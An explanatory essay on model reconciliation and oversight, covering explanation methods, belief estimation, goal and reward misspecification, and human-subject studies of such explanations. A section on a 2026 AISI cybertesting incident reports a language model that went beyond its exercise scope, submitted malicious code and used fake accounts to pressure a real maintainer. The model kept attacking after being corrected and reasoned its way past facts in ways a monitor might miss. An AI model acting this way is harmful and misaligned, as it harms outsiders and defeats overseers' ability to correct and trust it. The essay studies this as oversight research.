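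Conformant explanations tend to repeat what people already know. In Sreedharan and colleagues' search-and-rescue example, the robot is unsure about four of the commander's beliefs, so the commander could have any of sixteen models of the task. One explanation of three statements works for all sixteen, but the commander already knew one of the three, that the robot would need its hands to clear rubble. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that this repetition can annoy people and make them trust the robot less.

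The robot can shorten the explanation by asking a question first. In an example from the book by Sreedharan and colleagues, it asks the commander whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she does, its plan already looks best in every task model she might still have, and it doesn't need to explain anything. If she doesn't, it has to give the full explanation anyway, and the question has only made the exchange longer. A standard search would avoid asking because of that risk, so Sreedharan and colleagues give less weight to the branch where she doesn't know. They concede that asking questions to find out what can go unsaid resembles lying by omission.

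The answers may be more useful to an overseer than the time saved. Suppose the agent asks the engineer whether she knows that the payment server runs the old operating system, and she replies that the company replaced it last month. Her reply is good evidence that $M^R$ is wrong, but the search for an explanation uses it only to fill in $M^H$, so it would list her correct belief as an error to remove. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the robot's task model can be wrong and that interaction can improve it, but their search never changes $M^R$.

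### Estimating beliefs from a conversation

If the agent has a longer conversation with someone, it can keep refining its estimate of what she believes. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, present a framework called Persona for doing this while the agent and the person exchange arguments. It starts by treating every combination of beliefs she might hold as equally likely. After each argument $A$, it updates the probability of each combination $m$:

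$$P_{\text{new}}(m) = \begin{cases} p(A)\,\dfrac{P_{\text{old}}(m)}{P_{\text{old}}(A)} & \text{if the premises of } A \text{ hold in } m \\[2ex] \bigl(1-p(A)\bigr)\,\dfrac{P_{\text{old}}(m)}{1-P_{\text{old}}(A)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $p(A)$ is the probability the person gives to the argument being true, and $P_{\text{old}}(A)$ is the total probability the agent gave, before the update, to the combinations that fit the argument. After the update, those combinations have a total probability of $p(A)$, and the rest have a total of $1 - p(A)$.

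The paper's worked example has three true-or-false statements, which give eight possible combinations. For the payment server, the statements could be that the operating system is old, that version 4 is secure and that version 4 is the right choice. The agent argues that the operating system is old and that version 4 is therefore the right choice. The engineer puts her confidence in this argument at 0.6. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so Persona converts her rating from 0.6 to 0.67, using a curve that it fits to each person. She then replies, with a probability of 0.9, that version 4 is insecure and therefore the wrong choice.

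| What the engineer may believe | At the start | After the agent's argument | After her reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| operating system old, version 4 right | 25% | 67% | 8% |
| version 4 insecure and wrong | 25% | 11% | 90% |
| anything else | 50% | 22% | 2% |

The agent has learned that she is worried about security, but it has lost most of what it knew about her other beliefs. The probability it assigns to her thinking the operating system is old rises from 50% to 78% after the first argument, then drops to 53% after her reply, although she didn't mention the operating system. She rates each argument as a whole, so when she rejects the conclusion, the agent can't tell whether she accepts the premise. An engineer who accepts the premise but still objects needs a different answer from one who thinks the agent has its facts wrong.

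Tang and colleagues tested Persona on 184 people, after excluding 16 of the 200 they recruited. An AI assistant argued over four or five rounds that a fictional venue was suitable for a company event. In each round, participants rated its argument, picked one of three counterarguments and ranked four overall views of the venue. The researchers then checked how well Persona predicted those rankings.

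Predictions for the fourth round were significantly better when Persona had learned from three earlier rounds than from one or two. Persona also beat older methods for estimating beliefs from arguments. Fitting a curve to each person improved predictions significantly in rounds two to four, but not in round five, compared with using one curve for everyone or no curve. Persona was no better than the same update rule without a curve at estimating how strongly people believed individual arguments.

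This is decent evidence that people's ratings help predict their later rankings when they choose from a short list. An overseer who raises an objection that isn't on the list is a much harder case. Persona assumes that both sides share a vocabulary and leaves the translation between ordinary language and logic to future work.

It's also unclear what the ratings measure. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the framework, treats a person's rating of the agent's argument as a measure of her trust in it. An overseer who accepts whatever the agent tells her will give the same high ratings as one who has checked the facts, so the agent will form the same estimate of both.

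### Predicting surprise instead

An agent could also skip estimating $M^H$ and learn directly which of its actions will surprise people. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo et al., 2019) gives the example of a warehouse robot that delivers boxes and sometimes detours to a station where it recharges and where fragile boxes must be inspected. A new employee who sees the detour doesn't know why the robot is making it.

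The researchers train a simple classifier, a decision tree, on people's reactions. Its input is one step of the robot's behaviour and the set of explanatory messages the person has already received, and its output is whether she will find the step puzzling. The robot then looks for the set of messages $m$ that minimises

$$C(m) + \alpha \cdot (\text{number of steps the classifier expects to puzzle her, given } m)$$

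where $C(m)$ is the cost of communicating the messages and $\alpha$ sets how much a puzzling step matters.

The researchers recruited 45 people online and used data from 38, dropping the seven who found nothing puzzling in the first demonstration. The classifier's score averaged 0.935 on data held back from training. Most of a warehouse robot's steps are ordinary moves, though, so a classifier that called every step unsurprising might also have scored quite well. All participants had received the same briefing, and the method assumes that future users will resemble the ones it learned from.

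One prediction was that the message "fragile boxes need to be inspected at station #1" would be enough to explain the detour, since people would infer that this box must be fragile. An MCE would have to state both facts, because the formal method does not account for what the listener can infer.

For an overseer, the longer explanation may be better. In the case of the outdated inventory file, the agent could tell the engineer only that version 5 does not run on the old operating system. That is true, but she would probably infer from it, wrongly, that the server still has the old system. The MCE would have stated the false claim explicitly, so she could have checked it. A method that learns which messages stop people from being puzzled is not trained to favor the explanation that exposes the error. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that it doesn't even require the messages to be true.

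### Leaving out unfamiliar terms

So far the person has understood every statement, whether or not she already believed it. Now suppose that the finance director has to approve the update, and that the agent's reasons are these:

1. The server runs the old operating system.
2. The old operating system has an outdated C library.
3. Version 5 does not run with an outdated C library.

The director has never heard of a C library. The agent can combine the last two statements into one, "version 5 does not run on the old operating system", and drop the term. Logicians call this forgetting. To forget a term, the agent combines statements that contain it in every way that cancels the term, adds the results to its list, and deletes every statement that still contains it. Any conclusion that doesn't mention the forgotten term still follows from the remaining statements.

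*PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) uses forgetting to adapt explanations to a person's vocabulary. Its program takes an ordinary reconciliation explanation and tries forgetting different sets of unfamiliar terms until the explanation is within a chosen length. It never forgets terms the person knows or terms in the conclusion. The length limit also gives the program a stopping point, because forgetting every unfamiliar term could leave an explanation that only repeats the conclusion. On the largest test problem, the program cut an explanation from 85 statements to 51 by forgetting 34 terms.

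One study tested explanations limited to terms the person knows, using 120 people who supervised an imaginary robot on a grid. The robot went where they had told it to go but also sent some data to their station, and they received an explanation for this. Random Greek letters replaced some of the words in the explanation, and participants learned what one, two or three of the letters meant. Half of them then received an explanation that used only terms they knew, and the other half received the full one. All participants rated their explanation on seven questions, with a maximum score of 5.

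| Letters the participant knew | "Helped me understand": adapted / full | "Could explain it to someone else": adapted / full | Questions with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 3.90 / 2.65 | 3.95 / 2.10 | 7 of 7 |
| two | 4.45 / 2.60 | 4.05 / 2.30 | 7 of 7 |
| three | 3.60 / 2.70 | 3.35 / 2.75 | 3 of 7 |

People clearly preferred explanations without meaningless symbols, but that is not a demanding test. The advantage was smaller for those who knew three letters, and with only 20 people in each group it's hard to say why. More importantly for oversight, the ratings measure how well people felt they understood. The experiment did not test whether they could tell a correct explanation from a faulty one.

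Forgetting could make that harder. Suppose someone has installed a newer C library on the payment server without replacing the operating system. Statement 2 is then false for this server, and version 5 would run. A system administrator who saw all three statements might notice the error. The finance director sees only the combined rule, so she can check only whether the server runs the old operating system. The administrator would confirm that it does, and she would not learn that the plan is wrong.

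Forgetting also requires the agent's reasons to exist as readable statements. Many AI systems learn their own internal representations, which mean nothing to a user. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues let the user supply the concepts instead. The book by Sreedharan and colleagues illustrates this with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a character has to get past a skull to reach a key. The user names concepts such as "skull on the left" and gives examples of game states with and without them. The system then trains one classifier per concept from these examples.

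Suppose she then asks why the character doesn't walk left. The system's simulator shows that this would fail but doesn't give the reason in words. The system lists which of her concepts are absent at the moment of failure, then samples other situations in which walking left succeeds. If a concept is absent in any of those, it can't be a requirement, so the system removes it from the list. Here only "skull not on the left" remains. If the list ends up empty, her vocabulary lacks the relevant concept, and the system shows her pairs of situations and prompts her to say what differs.

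That can work when she has the concept and forgot to mention it. If she doesn't have it, the system would have to teach it to her, and Sreedharan and colleagues know of no sufficiently general way to do that. A system that is better at a task than any human may well rely on distinctions that nobody has named yet.

### When the facts are not enough

Suppose a grandmaster and a beginner agree on every rule of chess and the position of every piece, but the beginner doesn't understand the grandmaster's move. Their task models are identical, so the reconciliation method has no differences to explain and returns an empty explanation. Its definitions imply that the beginner already sees that the move is best.

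The same thing can happen with any complicated plan. If each step has 20 possible actions, a person checking that a ten-step plan is the shortest has to rule out about 500 billion nine-step sequences alone.

This gap matters most when the system is more capable than its overseer. An agent can tell its overseer a fact in one sentence, but it can't pass on its ability to search through consequences that way. The better it is at searching, the more of its plans she will be unable to follow, even after she has heard all the facts. In their 2019 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues note that such a person needs to be told things that already follow from what she knows, and that it isn't clear how a program could generate those messages. The book adds that a systematic solution would need an accurate account of how much reasoning a person can do, which researchers are far from having.

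If the person names a foil, an alternative plan to compare with the agent's, she can usually follow the agent's answer because she has to trace only two plans instead of billions. The foil also reveals some of her beliefs. If the engineer proposes version 5, she probably doesn't know that it won't run. *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati) builds on this by treating her understanding as a less detailed version of the planner's task model. The agent adds only the details needed to show why her foil fails.

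The overseer still hasn't checked the alternatives she didn't think of. This is a serious limitation here because an overseer who plans less well than the system is unlikely to think of the best rival plan. Broader questions don't necessarily help. If she asks why the agent never uses a certain action, it may show her one plan that includes the action and is worse than its own. As Sreedharan and colleagues say in the book, this does not prove that every plan with that action is worse. An agent could choose a particularly bad example.

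Comparing plans takes effort too. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes a user study that compared complete explanations of a system's behaviour with contrastive ones, which covered only how it differed from behaviour people already knew. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer. People have to keep the known behaviour in mind to use a contrastive explanation, which may cancel out the benefit of a shorter text.

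**Explaining in stages.** The agent can divide a long plan at intermediate goals and explain how it reaches each one. It can also spread the explanation over time, as in *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019). Each piece is then small enough for a person to examine. But a plan can reach every intermediate goal in the best way and still be a poor plan. If a courier takes the fastest road from A to B and then the fastest road from B to C, and each drive takes three hours, the trip takes six hours, even if a direct road from A to C takes five. Checking each stage would not reveal the mistake, which was going through B.

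The most general of these remedies is to simplify the task, which Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati proposed in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler* (2025). In their example, a robot chef says it can't bake a cake. Its full task model includes the movements of its arm and the chance that something slips, which is too much for any user to search through. The robot finds that the cake would be impossible even if its arm could move freely and nothing ever slipped, because there is no whisk. It therefore shows the user a much simpler task in which mixing batter requires a whisk, and walks her through an attempt that fails at the mixing step. The researchers call such a demonstration an explanatory witness.

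The simplification has to preserve the answer to the user's question. Removing obstacles is safe when the claim is that something can't be done or that no better plan exists. If a cake can't be made with the obstacles removed, it can't be made with them in place either. Removing obstacles isn't safe when the claim is that the agent's own plan will succeed, because one of those obstacles might stop the plan. An overseer who wants to know both whether the plan works and whether it is the best one may therefore need two different simplifications.

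She also has to trust that the agent removed only obstacles. If the simplified task left out the option of borrowing a whisk from next door, the failed attempt at the mixing step would look just as convincing. The researchers' method rules out such omissions as long as the agent follows it. But the user can't confirm that it did without checking the full task model, which was too complicated for her.

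## Does a disagreement come from different beliefs or from different goals?

The engineer may know every relevant fact about the payment server and still reject version 4 because of its security hole. Suppose she would rather stop payments for an hour to replace the operating system and then install version 5, while the agent's goal is to update the library without interrupting payments.

### A goal is one more statement to edit

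The 2017 method can still produce an explanation for her, because it includes differences about the goal in its list of differences. Suppose she thinks the agent is aiming for an updated library with no known security hole. The agent then only has to tell her that closing security holes is not part of its goal. Once she removes that requirement from her picture of the agent, version 4 is the way to get an updated library that takes the least work, since version 5 would mean replacing the operating system first. This one-statement explanation is complete, but it doesn't mention payments, so she still doesn't know what the agent is trying to do.

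This may be enough for someone who works alongside a robot and wants to predict its next move. An overseer also has to ask whether the agent should have that goal. Model reconciliation corrects her belief about the agent's goal, but it can't resolve a difference between that goal and the one she wants the agent to have. Every correction has to agree with $M^R$, so the method can't express a correction such as "the agent ought to care about security."

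| Situation | What the agent tells her | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks the operating system is new, but it is old | the operating system is old | her belief |
| The agent's inventory file is outdated, and the operating system is new | the operating system is old | the agent's belief |
| She thinks the agent puts security first, but the company told it to put payments first | closing security holes is not part of the goal | her picture of the agent's goal |
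| The company wants security first, but the agent puts payments first | closing security holes is not part of the goal | the agent's goal |

The agent gives the same explanation whether the mistake is hers or its own. If they disagree about the operating system, she can find out who is wrong by looking at the server, but that won't settle whether an hour of payments matters more than a security hole. That decision belongs to whoever has the authority to make it, which at this company is not the agent. The agent may well have better information than she does about the consequences of a breach or an outage, and it should share it with her, but the choice is still hers.

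Action costs also make it harder to tell beliefs from goals. "Stopping payments for an hour costs 50" might be an estimate of lost fees, which an overseer could check against the accounts. It might also reflect how heavily the agent's developer weighted interruptions. The formalism represents both in the same way, so an overseer who hears the statement can't tell whether she is learning a fact or a priority.

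### Working out what someone wanted

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) reverses the method, so that the agent uses the person's beliefs to correct its own goal. In the paper's example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's quickest plan uses the nearest tea leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good tea but didn't say so. She does give the robot a plan: fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves and make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

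The robot can't follow this plan, but it can use it to learn what she wants. It simulates the plan in $M^H$, where robots can climb ladders, to find the end state she would have expected. In that state there is a cup of tea, the leaves are good, the ladder stands by the cupboard and the robot has used it. Whatever she wants must be among these facts, so the robot has to find out which of them she cares about and look for its own way to bring them about. It only has to match the outcome she expected, whereas an explicable plan would imitate the behaviour.

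To define a misaligned goal, let $S^R(\pi)$ be the set of facts that are true after plan $\pi$ according to the agent's task model. The user states a goal $G^H$ but really wants $G^*$, which contains $G^H$ and perhaps more. The stated goal is misaligned if the agent could achieve it without achieving the real one:

$$\text{there is a plan } \pi \text{ such that } G^H \subseteq S^R(\pi) \text{ but } G^* \not\subseteq S^R(\pi)$$

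Whether a request is misaligned therefore depends on its wording and on the agent's circumstances. "Make tea" would be perfectly aligned in a kitchen with only good leaves. One bad plan is enough to make a goal misaligned, so most everyday requests are probably misaligned.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm first checks whether the robot can achieve everything in the state the user expected. If it can, it does so without asking, because that state is certain to include what she wants. Otherwise it asks her about one fact at a time. If she wants it to be true, the robot adds it to the goal, and gives up if the larger goal is impossible. If she doesn't care, the robot drops that fact from the expected state and checks whether it can now achieve the rest.

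The questions have to be specific. Asking "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?" gets the answer, but asking "are you sure that's all you want?" won't work, because nobody would think to specify that tea should contain water.

The robot chooses what to ask partly by estimating how likely each fact $f$ is to be part of the real goal:

$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H) - C(\hat\pi_f)|}$$

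Here $C(\pi^H)$ is the cost of the user's plan, and $C(\hat\pi_f)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost plan, in her picture, that achieves both the stated goal and $f$. A larger $\beta$ means the robot expects people to plan more efficiently. Her plan with the ladder has five steps, while plain tea would take two. If she wanted good leaves, five steps would be the minimum, so the formula gives "good leaves" a high score. It gives "the robot used the ladder" an equally high score, since that would also explain the extra steps. The robot can't tell from her plan alone which was her purpose and which was only a means.

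"Made with water" scores only about a twentieth as much with $\beta = 1$, because wanting water would not explain the ladder. She does want water, but the algorithm still works despite this bad estimate because it keeps trying to achieve every fact until she says she doesn't need it.

The robot asked an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs of the tea example. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tried 25 standard planning problems, five from each of five domains. They deleted one fact from each goal to imitate an incomplete request, and made $M^H$ by deleting random preconditions and effects. The algorithm needed no questions in 13 of the problems. In the other 12, it asked 28% to 95% as many questions as a program that asks about every fact. It did worst in BlocksWorld, where it saved at most about one question on average. The most it asked was 29 questions out of a possible 55, in a Rover problem.

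A program that knew the true goal answered all these questions. A person might lose patience well before the 29th question, or answer some carelessly. The method also protects only what its vocabulary includes. If the user wants the cupboard left undamaged when tea is made, the task model needs a fact such as "the cupboard is undamaged".

In the payment-server case, the engineer might counter version 4 with her own plan to install version 5 and restart the server. In $M^H$, that plan ends with the newest library, no known security hole and payments running as before. The agent can't provide all three, so it asks whether she would mind an interruption or a security hole. Her answer shows her priorities even though her plan would have failed. But the agent uses its own task model to judge what is achievable, so if its inventory file is outdated, it will ask her to give up something she could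 have had and record her reluctant answer as a preference.

### When the instruction is a reward

Developers often give a system a reward function instead of a goal. A reward function awards points for the system's actions or the states it reaches, and the system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that earns the most points. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) treat the reward function as a person's attempt to get some behaviour she has in mind, given what she believes about the system.

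They describe that behaviour by how often the system visits particular states, with later visits counting for less. The frequency for state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is $x^\pi(s)$, and each expectation limits the total frequency for some set of states. For instance, $x^\pi(s) = 0$ means the system must never enter $s$, and $x^\pi(s) > 0$ means it must visit $s$ at some point. The person's expectation set is the complete list of these expectations.

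A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy the developer thinks the system might choose would meet all her expectations in $M^H$. It is misspecified if it is human-sufficient but at least one policy that is optimal in $M^R$ violates one of those expectations. Under this definition, a developer can carefully work out what her reward function will lead to, find nothing wrong, and still have misspecified it because she relied on false beliefs about the system.

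Mechergui and Sreedharan's first theorem is that, for some pairs of task models and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified, so no single function produces what the human wants in both her model of the task and the agent's. If that is right, looking for her "true" reward function is sometimes a mistake.

The proof is a short sketch that relies on one example. An agent can press one of two switches, and then it can't act again. The left switch leads to a safe state and the right one to an unsafe state. The supervisor wants the safe state, but she thinks the switches are the other way round.

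Suppose first that the agent earns points only for pressing a switch. The supervisor gets what she wants in $M^H$ only if she gives at least as many points for the right switch as for the left. The agent ends up safe only if she gives strictly more points for the left switch than for the right. No reward function meets both conditions, which proves the theorem.

Now suppose the reward depends on the state the agent reaches, with 1 point for the safe state and 0 for the unsafe one. The supervisor predicts that the agent will press the right switch, but it presses the left. She is surprised by the choice but gets the outcome she wanted, so the reward function satisfies both sides and the case is no longer a counterexample.

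The paper's theory excludes this solution because it attaches rewards to actions taken in a state, and the agent takes no actions in the two end states. If the agent could earn points by "staying" in an end state, the problem would disappear even within the theory. The paper's experiments attach rewards to states alone, and the two-switch example doesn't work under that setup.

The theorem still holds for rewards on states, but it needs a different example. Suppose a hospital robot has to visit the pharmacy and the ward, and at every step it earns points for the place it is in. Once it reaches the ward, it stays there. The supervisor thinks the only way to the ward is through the pharmacy, and that the robot could stay at the pharmacy for good. To make it move on, she must award at least as many points per step for the ward as for the pharmacy. In fact, the robot can't stay at the pharmacy,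 and a second corridor leads straight to the ward. Going through the pharmacy replaces one step at the ward with one at the pharmacy, so the robot will reliably make the detour only if the pharmacy is worth more points per step, which contradicts the first requirement.

So the result holds, but more narrowly than the two-switch example suggests. The supervisor's confusion about the switches matters only if she rewards a means to her end. If she rewards the end itself, her false beliefs do no harm until she has to weigh several ends against each other, as with the pharmacy and the ward. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the theorem rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which looks for one reward function that fits both the setting the designer had in mind and the real one, but the theorem shows only that such methods must sometimes fail.

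### Recovering expectations from a reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan then show how to recover some expectations from the reward function. They assume that the person only wants the agent to visit some states and avoid others, and that the agent knows $M^H$. She can't have meant to forbid a state that some optimal policy in $M^H$ visits, or to require a state that some optimal policy skips, since she would have noticed the problem and chosen a different reward. The states she may have forbidden are therefore those that no optimal policy in $M^H$ visits, and the states she may have required are those that every optimal policy visits.

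The agent builds the lists with linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under constraints. The unknowns $x(s,a)$ are how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and the basic program finds the best policy:

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s,a) = \delta(s,s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,T(s',a',s) \;\text{ for every } s$$

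The constraint ensures that every visit to a state $s$ is accounted for, either because the agent started there, in which case $\delta(s,s_0) = 1$, or because an earlier action brought it there. $T(s',a',s)$ is the probability that action $a'$ leads from $s'$ to $s$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later visits count for less. To test a state, the agent considers only policies with the best possible total reward and checks whether any of them visits the state, or whether any avoids it.

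Finally, the agent switches to its own task model and looks for a policy that avoids every state on the first list and visits every state on the second. If no such policy exists, the program identifies the states that prevent one, and the agent asks "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" about those states. The paper prints the condition for required states as a frequency of at least zero, which every policy satisfies, so a working program needs a small positive minimum.

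The tests used small grid worlds in which the human was wrong about obstacles, doors, paths, terrain or a moving walkway. The method asked an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the type and size of grid. Its average time was under four minutes for every type and size. A rival method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A simplified form of inverse reward design took less than a second but violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations.

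The comparison with inverse reward design is lopsided, because the new method could query a program that always gave the right answer, while inverse reward design couldn't make queries. The result is good evidence that querying helps. As in the tests of goal alignment, no people took part, and the agent had a perfect copy of $M^H$. A related problem arises when people with false beliefs rate a system's behaviour, because their ratings also mix beliefs with values.

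### Correcting a belief to see what changes

If $M^H$ is correct, the agent can attribute whatever the engineer's beliefs don't explain to her goals. Otherwise, the same objection fits several combinations of beliefs and goals. She may reject version 4 because she thinks version 5 will run and wants payments to continue, or because she knows version 5 won't run and cares more about security than about payments.

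One way to find out is to correct the suspected belief and see whether she changes her mind. Suppose the agent thinks the two explanations are equally likely and tells her that the operating system is old. If she was misinformed, there is an 80% chance that she will believe the agent and accept version 4. If she has different priorities, she will keep objecting. She keeps objecting, so the probability that she has different priorities rises to

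$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 83\%$$

If she distrusts the agent and has only a 30% chance of believing it, the same objection raises the probability that their goals differ to only 59%. She may also persist because she knows that the company has replaced the operating system, in which case the agent should correct its own belief. The test is much more informative when she can check the evidence herself than when she has only the agent's word. If she accepts version 4, she may have learned something or simply given in.

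An overseer can run the same test on an AI system that has done something harmful. If the system acted on a false belief, correcting that belief should change what it does.

### A test on a language model

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5 in an exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing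 to do with the exercise, into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it might have mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, which would be a belief mismatch. The researchers were still unsure in August how far it had believed this, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

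Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried correcting the belief. During long tasks, a language model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, and added as many as 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, that the internet was real and that an attack would have real consequences. Mythos 5 continued from the edited summary, while another program made up the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet.

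When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the situation, it needed about four clarifications before it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation as well as attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The most obvious explanation is a difference in goals. Mythos 5 had the facts, could state what they implied, and attacked anyway, but an explicit prohibition usually stopped it. This is good evidence that a lack of information was not the whole problem. The prohibition's effect also shows that Mythos 5 was using the summary, so the clarifications didn't fail because it ignored everything there. But the section containing the prohibition also repeated that the people were real and outside the exercise, so the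 experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the prohibition from the effect of stating the facts more forcefully.

A simple goal mismatch is a less convincing explanation because one of the 16 clarifications was that the attack would not help Mythos 5 get the protected data. A system that accepted all 16 and whose only goal was to finish the task would have had no reason to continue. Mythos 5 therefore either had another goal or was not acting as if the clarifications were true.

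There is evidence that a disagreement can come from different goals. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. In 18 of the 25 runs, another language model judged that what Mythos 5 had seen counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise, and in only one did it judge that the evidence favoured a link.

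Mythos 5's reasons were often poor. For example, it noted that the project included an instruction file for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human developers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than the same company's less capable models did, so a lack of ability is not a good explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model complete its tasks, though they had little direct evidence about the training.

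If they are right, the test in the previous section has a basic weakness, because it assumes that a corrected belief stays corrected. Here, pursuing the task may have kept bringing the false belief back, so the overseer would see what looked like a difference in beliefs but was caused by a goal.

The experiment does not show what Mythos 5 believed while it was acting. Its answers to direct questions may not reflect what guided its actions, and the researchers suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. The replay was also a simulation, so although the clarifications were accurate about the original incident, a language model that disbelieved them during the replay would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues think this had little effect on their main findings, since Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of these runs whether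 its tool results were simulated.

Other language models showed the same gap between answers and actions. The researchers compared seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and six often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, they found clear evidence of a gap in only three models. An overseer who infers a model's beliefs from one answer could easily get them wrong.

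A system's stated reasons for holding back are also informative. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. In the rest, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning trace, the text it writes before acting. Claude Opus 5 attempted the delivery in 1% of runs, and otherwise mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A system that stops because of an obstacle will probably continue if someone removes the obstacle, whatever the system believes about the target. This comparison is valid only if both systems reported their reasons honestly, which the researchers could not verify.

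Some false beliefs come from the people in charge. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers told the language model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The testers' statement needed correcting, whatever else was wrong with the language model's behaviour.

An overseer of the AISI exercise could have stepped in without first settling whether beliefs or goals were at fault. "The maintainer is part of the exercise" is a specific claim, and AISI's staff could have checked it against their own list of targets. But a reviewer might accept the claim because it makes the behaviour look reasonable. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's automated monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the language model's faulty reasoning made its actions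 seem justified.

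## What have experiments with people found about reconciliation explanations?

Model reconciliation works only if the listener takes in each correction, looks at the plan again and reaches the conclusion that the agent predicted. Chakraborti and colleagues first tested whether people do this in 2018, in two studies based on the search-and-rescue robot, using maps of a damaged building where rubble blocks some of the paths. They reported the studies again at a conference in 2019, and Sreedharan and colleagues included them in a 2021 journal article. Neither later publication added participants, so all three count as one set of evidence.

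### What people choose to explain

In the first study, participants played the robot. They saw the true map with a route marked on it, next to a teammate's outdated map. They had to correct the outdated map until the teammate would see that the route was possible and the best one. Chakraborti and colleagues recruited students by email, paid them $10 each and gave them 12 routes to explain. The researchers dropped five people who had misread the instructions. That left 22, of whom 12 could explain as they liked and 10 were told to use as little information as possible.

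The 12 people who could explain however they liked mostly marked every difference between the maps. Most of the 10 who had to be brief produced minimally complete explanations (MCEs). Few people in either group showed only that the route was possible, without showing that it was the best. The researchers had wrongly predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details even without being told to. They suggest this happened because the maps differed in few places and participants had no time limit.

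An overseer might well prefer the longer version, since an MCE can leave her unaware of rubble that would stop the next robot.

The study is weaker evidence that people naturally explain plans by pointing out differences, because the researchers first showed participants how to mark corrections on a map. They did this deliberately, since their method starts from such corrections. Participants agreed more readily that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes. Some compared the route with specific alternatives the teammate might have had in mind, or worked out the cost of each. Others left out anything the teammate could infer from watching the robot succeed, for example that a corridor must be clear because the robot has just driven through it. An overseer who has to approve a plan in advance can't make such inferences.

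### Judging the robot's plans

In the second study, 27 people aged 19 to 31 played the commander. They looked at an outdated map, received a route from the robot and had to decide whether it was the best route or only a possible one. They could ask for an explanation first, or skip to the next of the 12 maps.

| What the participant did | Points |
|---|---|
| Judged the route correctly | +50 |
| Judged it incorrectly | −20 |
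| Asked for an explanation | −5 |
| Passed | 0 |
| Accepted an impossible route | −400 |

Participants earned $10 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score. The 400-point penalty could never apply, because every route in the study was possible. The researchers included it to stop people from gambling on routes they didn't understand.

When participants asked about the robot's best route, the robot gave them one of three kinds of explanation, chosen at random: a minimally complete explanation (MCE), a list of all the differences between its model and theirs, or an incomplete explanation that showed only that the route was possible. On four or five of the maps (the researchers give both numbers), the incomplete explanation did not rule out a better route.

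People who asked for an explanation then mostly judged the route correctly, whichever kind they received. This supports the method's most basic assumption, that people can update their understanding of a task from a list of corrections and work out what those corrections mean for the plan. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had tested it on people before.

The test was easier than it sounds, though, because the correct answer after an MCE or a full list was always "best route". A participant who believed everything and always gave that answer would have made no mistakes in those cases. A different answer could be correct only after an incomplete explanation, and only on those four or five maps. Assuming that the robot chose evenly among the three kinds of explanation and that people asked for one about 60% of the time, there were fewer than 30 such judgments in the whole study.

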